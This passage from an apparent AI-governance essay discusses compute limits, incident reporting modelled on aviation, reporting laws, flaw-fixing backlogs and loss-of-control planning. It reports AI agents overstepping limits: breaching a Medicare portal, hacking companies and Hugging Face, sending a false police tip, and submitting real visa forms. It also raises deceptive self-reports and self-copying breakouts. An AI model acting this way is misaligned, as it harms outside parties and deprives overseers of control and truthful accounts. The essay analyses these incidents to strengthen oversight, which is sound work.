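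Rivals abroad are harder to deal with. Gan limits the delay to 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival needs about a year to catch up. The main results use at most five and a half months, which seems to fit safely within that limit, but the rival in Gan's model never reacts. A real rival might speed up when it saw its chance, or steal an AI model instead of spending a year catching up. Amodei's "extra year or two" would also use up a one-year lead if only American companies slowed down. He wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China, and a delay that long would probably need both.

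Delay also means that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this seriously. Moving compute to customers would recover some of the delayed benefits. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers' share of compute rises from about a fifth to half, so hospitals and laboratories could use existing models far more, though they would wait longer for better ones. The extra sales would also pay for more chips and, if the limits ended, faster research later.

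Safety research that also improves capabilities could weaken the limits. For example, a company might use its safety allocation to teach models to find their own mistakes, which would also make them better researchers. Counting such mixed work as capability research, as Dean and Larsen would, would prevent this, but useful safety training would then have to compete for the much smaller capability budget. It might be better to let companies count mixed work as safety research if they publish it, but publication would pass the capability gains to every rival.

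Finally, a limit is no use if nobody can tell whether companies obey it. Dean and Larsen hope that strong audits could measure compute shares with an error of about 6%, which is much more precise than any measure of the pace of progress. After 11 weeks with unusual access to Anthropic's data, METR could only estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on which reasonable assumptions it used. A law that forbade companies to progress more than twice as fast as before would therefore be almost impossible to enforce. A regulator could instead enforce the compute shares, and use measured progress to decide whether the capability share is still too high.

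## Reporting incidents and limiting damage

When a harm gets past every forecast, test and rule, people can still notice it early, stop it spreading, repair the damage and change their practices. Speed matters most for harms that spread by themselves. Suppose a fault harms 10 people on the first day and twice as many on each day after that. The number harmed after n days is

10 × (2ⁿ − 1)

which is 310 after 5 days and 10,230 after 10. Halving the time it takes to notice and stop the fault would spare 97% of the victims.

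AI companies were slow to disclose incidents several times in 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to admit publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

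In a third case, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and the police heard about it in early October, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A law requiring Anthropic to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it would probably have changed nothing, because nearly all the delay came before Anthropic noticed.

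### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, the same misunderstanding had led another airline's crew to narrowly miss the same ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody warned pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, soon set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to pass on such warnings.

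A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant who sees something unsafe can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation, even if nobody was hurt. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details before they remove the names. They then look for recurring hazards and alert the FAA and the airlines, which can correct a chart or a procedure. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reported it promptly usually escapes a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body with no regulatory power, investigates the accidents.

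Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source did. They also cite an estimate from medicine that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. At the top of that range, a fault that causes one disaster every ten years would also cause a near miss about every 12 days, and each one could warn investigators.

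### What an AI version would need

A reporting system for AI first has to define which events count. A good starting point is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is affected. A near miss is an event that made such an incident imminent or reasonably foreseeable. If an attacker tricks the agent, the agencies don't treat the result as primarily a control incident, because the attacker gave the instruction.

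For example, one of Anthropic's test models had to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a government website and, over two episodes, submitted 20 incomplete applications. Officials processed none of them. A reporting system that recorded only injuries or financial losses would have missed this incident, which revealed a serious weakness in how Anthropic confined its models.

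The system also needs reports from people other than the developer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Users, contractors and outsiders who receive strange messages from an agent need somewhere to send a report.

Companies that report incidents also need protection, because a candid report records what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer points out that this is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. Wei and Heim find that a single reporting system rarely works for both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. The sensible arrangement is a confidential channel for near misses, run by a body that can't impose penalties, and a compulsory one for serious harm, run by a regulator.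 The confidential channel's protection shouldn't excuse a company that harmed someone and hid it.

Someone independent then has to investigate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a standing board that would find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend changes. Finally, developers have to act on the findings. Under the US guidance, they should verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent, which is useful because the company has to fix the fault before it gets its system back.

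The comparison with aviation has limits. When US railways copied aviation's reporting system, also with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because they compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Pilots can usually explain their mistakes, but an AI agent's account of its actions may be wrong or deceptive, so investigators would need tamper-resistant logs. A company may also replace an AI model within months, whereas a misleading aviation chart may stay in use for decades. Lessons about one model will therefore date quickly unless investigators use them to learn how to test and confine any model.

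### Which reports the law requires

| Place | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| California | Death or injury from stolen or altered model files or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
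| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours |
| US federal level | No law clearly requires a report; the White House tells companies to disclose incidents | Immediately, with no stated penalty |

The European entry covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Those that signed the EU's code of practice must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

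These definitions leave out most of what went wrong in 2026. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout, in which an agent escapes its limits, has clearly met California's standard. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported the hack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack at all. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

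Reporting rules cover near misses less well than incidents that cause harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the twenty. California's clause on deceptive models comes closest to such a duty, since it requires no injury.

Companies use narrow definitions to avoid reporting incidents. Wei and Heim cite research on US data breaches, which found that compulsory reporting to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But where the law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole.

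The US federal government moved quickly in October 2026, though without passing a law. Aydogan (2026) reported in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that, after the visa incident, the White House's AI task force called disclosure and repair a national security obligation but named no means of enforcement. On 15 October the task force held its first formal meeting and assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its 120 days run out in mid-February 2027.

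In November the task force reportedly urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, for 12 months. The source, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is a software vendor's news page, so the details may be unreliable. If the report is right, the government has moved towards aviation's practice of protecting those who report incidents, but 12 months is too short to build much trust because a company might still be investigating an incident when the protection ended. In December the six companies that signed the White House's AI accord accepted dates for hiring auditors, setting control standards and holding board reviews. Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists no date for incident reporting.

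### What public databases miss

Volunteers and international bodies have collected reports of AI incidents for years. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions of harm and near harm, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, searches news reports. Both therefore depend on someone outside the AI company noticing a problem. They will tend to overlook near misses inside laboratories and slow, small harms spread over many people, such as a chatbot that makes thousands of users slightly more anxious.

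Wei and Heim add that the databases often lack the technical detail needed to learn from an event, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not industry. The databases are good evidence that a kind of harm happens, but they don't record how much people use each system, so they are poor evidence of how often it happens. If reports double while use triples, the systems may have become safer, or journalists may be reporting a smaller share of incidents.

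### When finding faults outruns fixing them

Reports prevent harm only if somebody acts on them, and software security shows what happens when flaws suddenly become easier to find. By mid-November, security researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic (2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

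Repair has not kept up. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) described in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so the fixed share was

217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4%

The figure probably overstates the backlog, because some reports were recent and maintainers may have fixed some flaws before anyone updated the ledger. But users are not protected until they install a fix.

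If 1.4% of these 5,083 flaws would attract attackers, about 71 matter most. Fixing 217 flaws at random would catch about three of them, while a perfect choice would catch all 71 with a third as many fixes. Nobody can choose perfectly, but money could do more good if spent on ranking flaws than on finding more.

Repair also needs funding. Suppose finding a flaw costs $100 and fixing it costs $2,000. A donor with $1 million could pay to find 10,000 flaws and fix none, or to find and fix 476. The longer list would look more impressive in an annual report, but it would also be more useful to an attacker who stole it. Flaws still have to be found before they can be fixed, and users who are told about a dangerous feature can switch it off. But once there is a backlog of unfixed flaws, additional money should usually go to maintainers, or to AI tools that supply a tested fix with each report. Funders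 of AI incident reporting should likewise budget for investigators and engineers from the start.

### Resilience, and harms that leave no second chance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the broadest case for this kind of work in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They call a danger speculative when nobody knows whether its probability is above zero. They argue that confining powerful models to a few companies to prevent such dangers could backfire, because it would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning policies that help society absorb and recover from harm. Examples include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences for software, which help whichever forecast turns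 out to be right.

That last point is the argument's main strength, because forecasters have done badly on AI. But resilience requires spare capacity for repair, and the software figures show that the maintainers who would supply it are already overwhelmed.

The main reply is that some harms leave nobody to recover. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that people can't handle threats of extinction by trial and error. A simple formula separates the two cases:

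expected loss = p × L × (1 − r)

The expected loss from a harm is p × L × (1 − r), where p is the chance of the harm, L is the damage if nobody responds, and r is the share of that damage a good response avoids. For stolen customer records, better preparation might raise r from 0.2 to 0.6, which halves the expected loss even if nobody knows p. For extinction, r is zero however much anyone spends on recovery, so only lowering p helps.

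Narayanan and Kapoor later narrowed the disagreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written in 2025 with members of the AI Futures Project. They accepted that if very strong general AI arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology. Both sides also supported transparency and reporting. They still disagree about which kind of AI is coming. While the answer is uncertain, society needs resilience and some prevention, including rules that take effect before any harm occurs. Near-miss reports serve both purposes, because no one would be left to learn from an actual extinction.

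### Emergency plans for loss of control

Some harms fall between stolen records and extinction, and for these r depends on how quickly someone responds. If an AI system starts copying itself onto outside computers, its operator might be able to stop it in the first hour but not after a week. The US guidance asks developers to write down their responses to defined scenarios, build ways to cut off an agent rapidly, and run drills. The guidance is voluntary and mainly covers training and testing.

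Government planning is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, businesses that deploy AI, and users as work still to do. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) proposes ways to detect, escalate and contain such an emergency. RAND is a research organisation, so its proposals don't give anyone the authority to switch off a data centre.

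CISA ran two exercises with AI companies in 2024 on security incidents involving AI systems. RAND ran another, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), in which the players acted as senior US officials during an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure. Their choices depended heavily on whether a hostile country or an AI system acting alone was responsible, and at first they couldn't tell which. A threat of retaliation may deter a government, but it would have no effect on an AI system acting alone.

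Exercises like these can also start too late. A drill that began with the alarm would have left out the slowest part of the July 2026 test incident, the three days before anyone noticed it. In a better drill, the organizers would hide a simulated fault in ordinary work without telling the staff on duty, then measure how long the staff take to find it.
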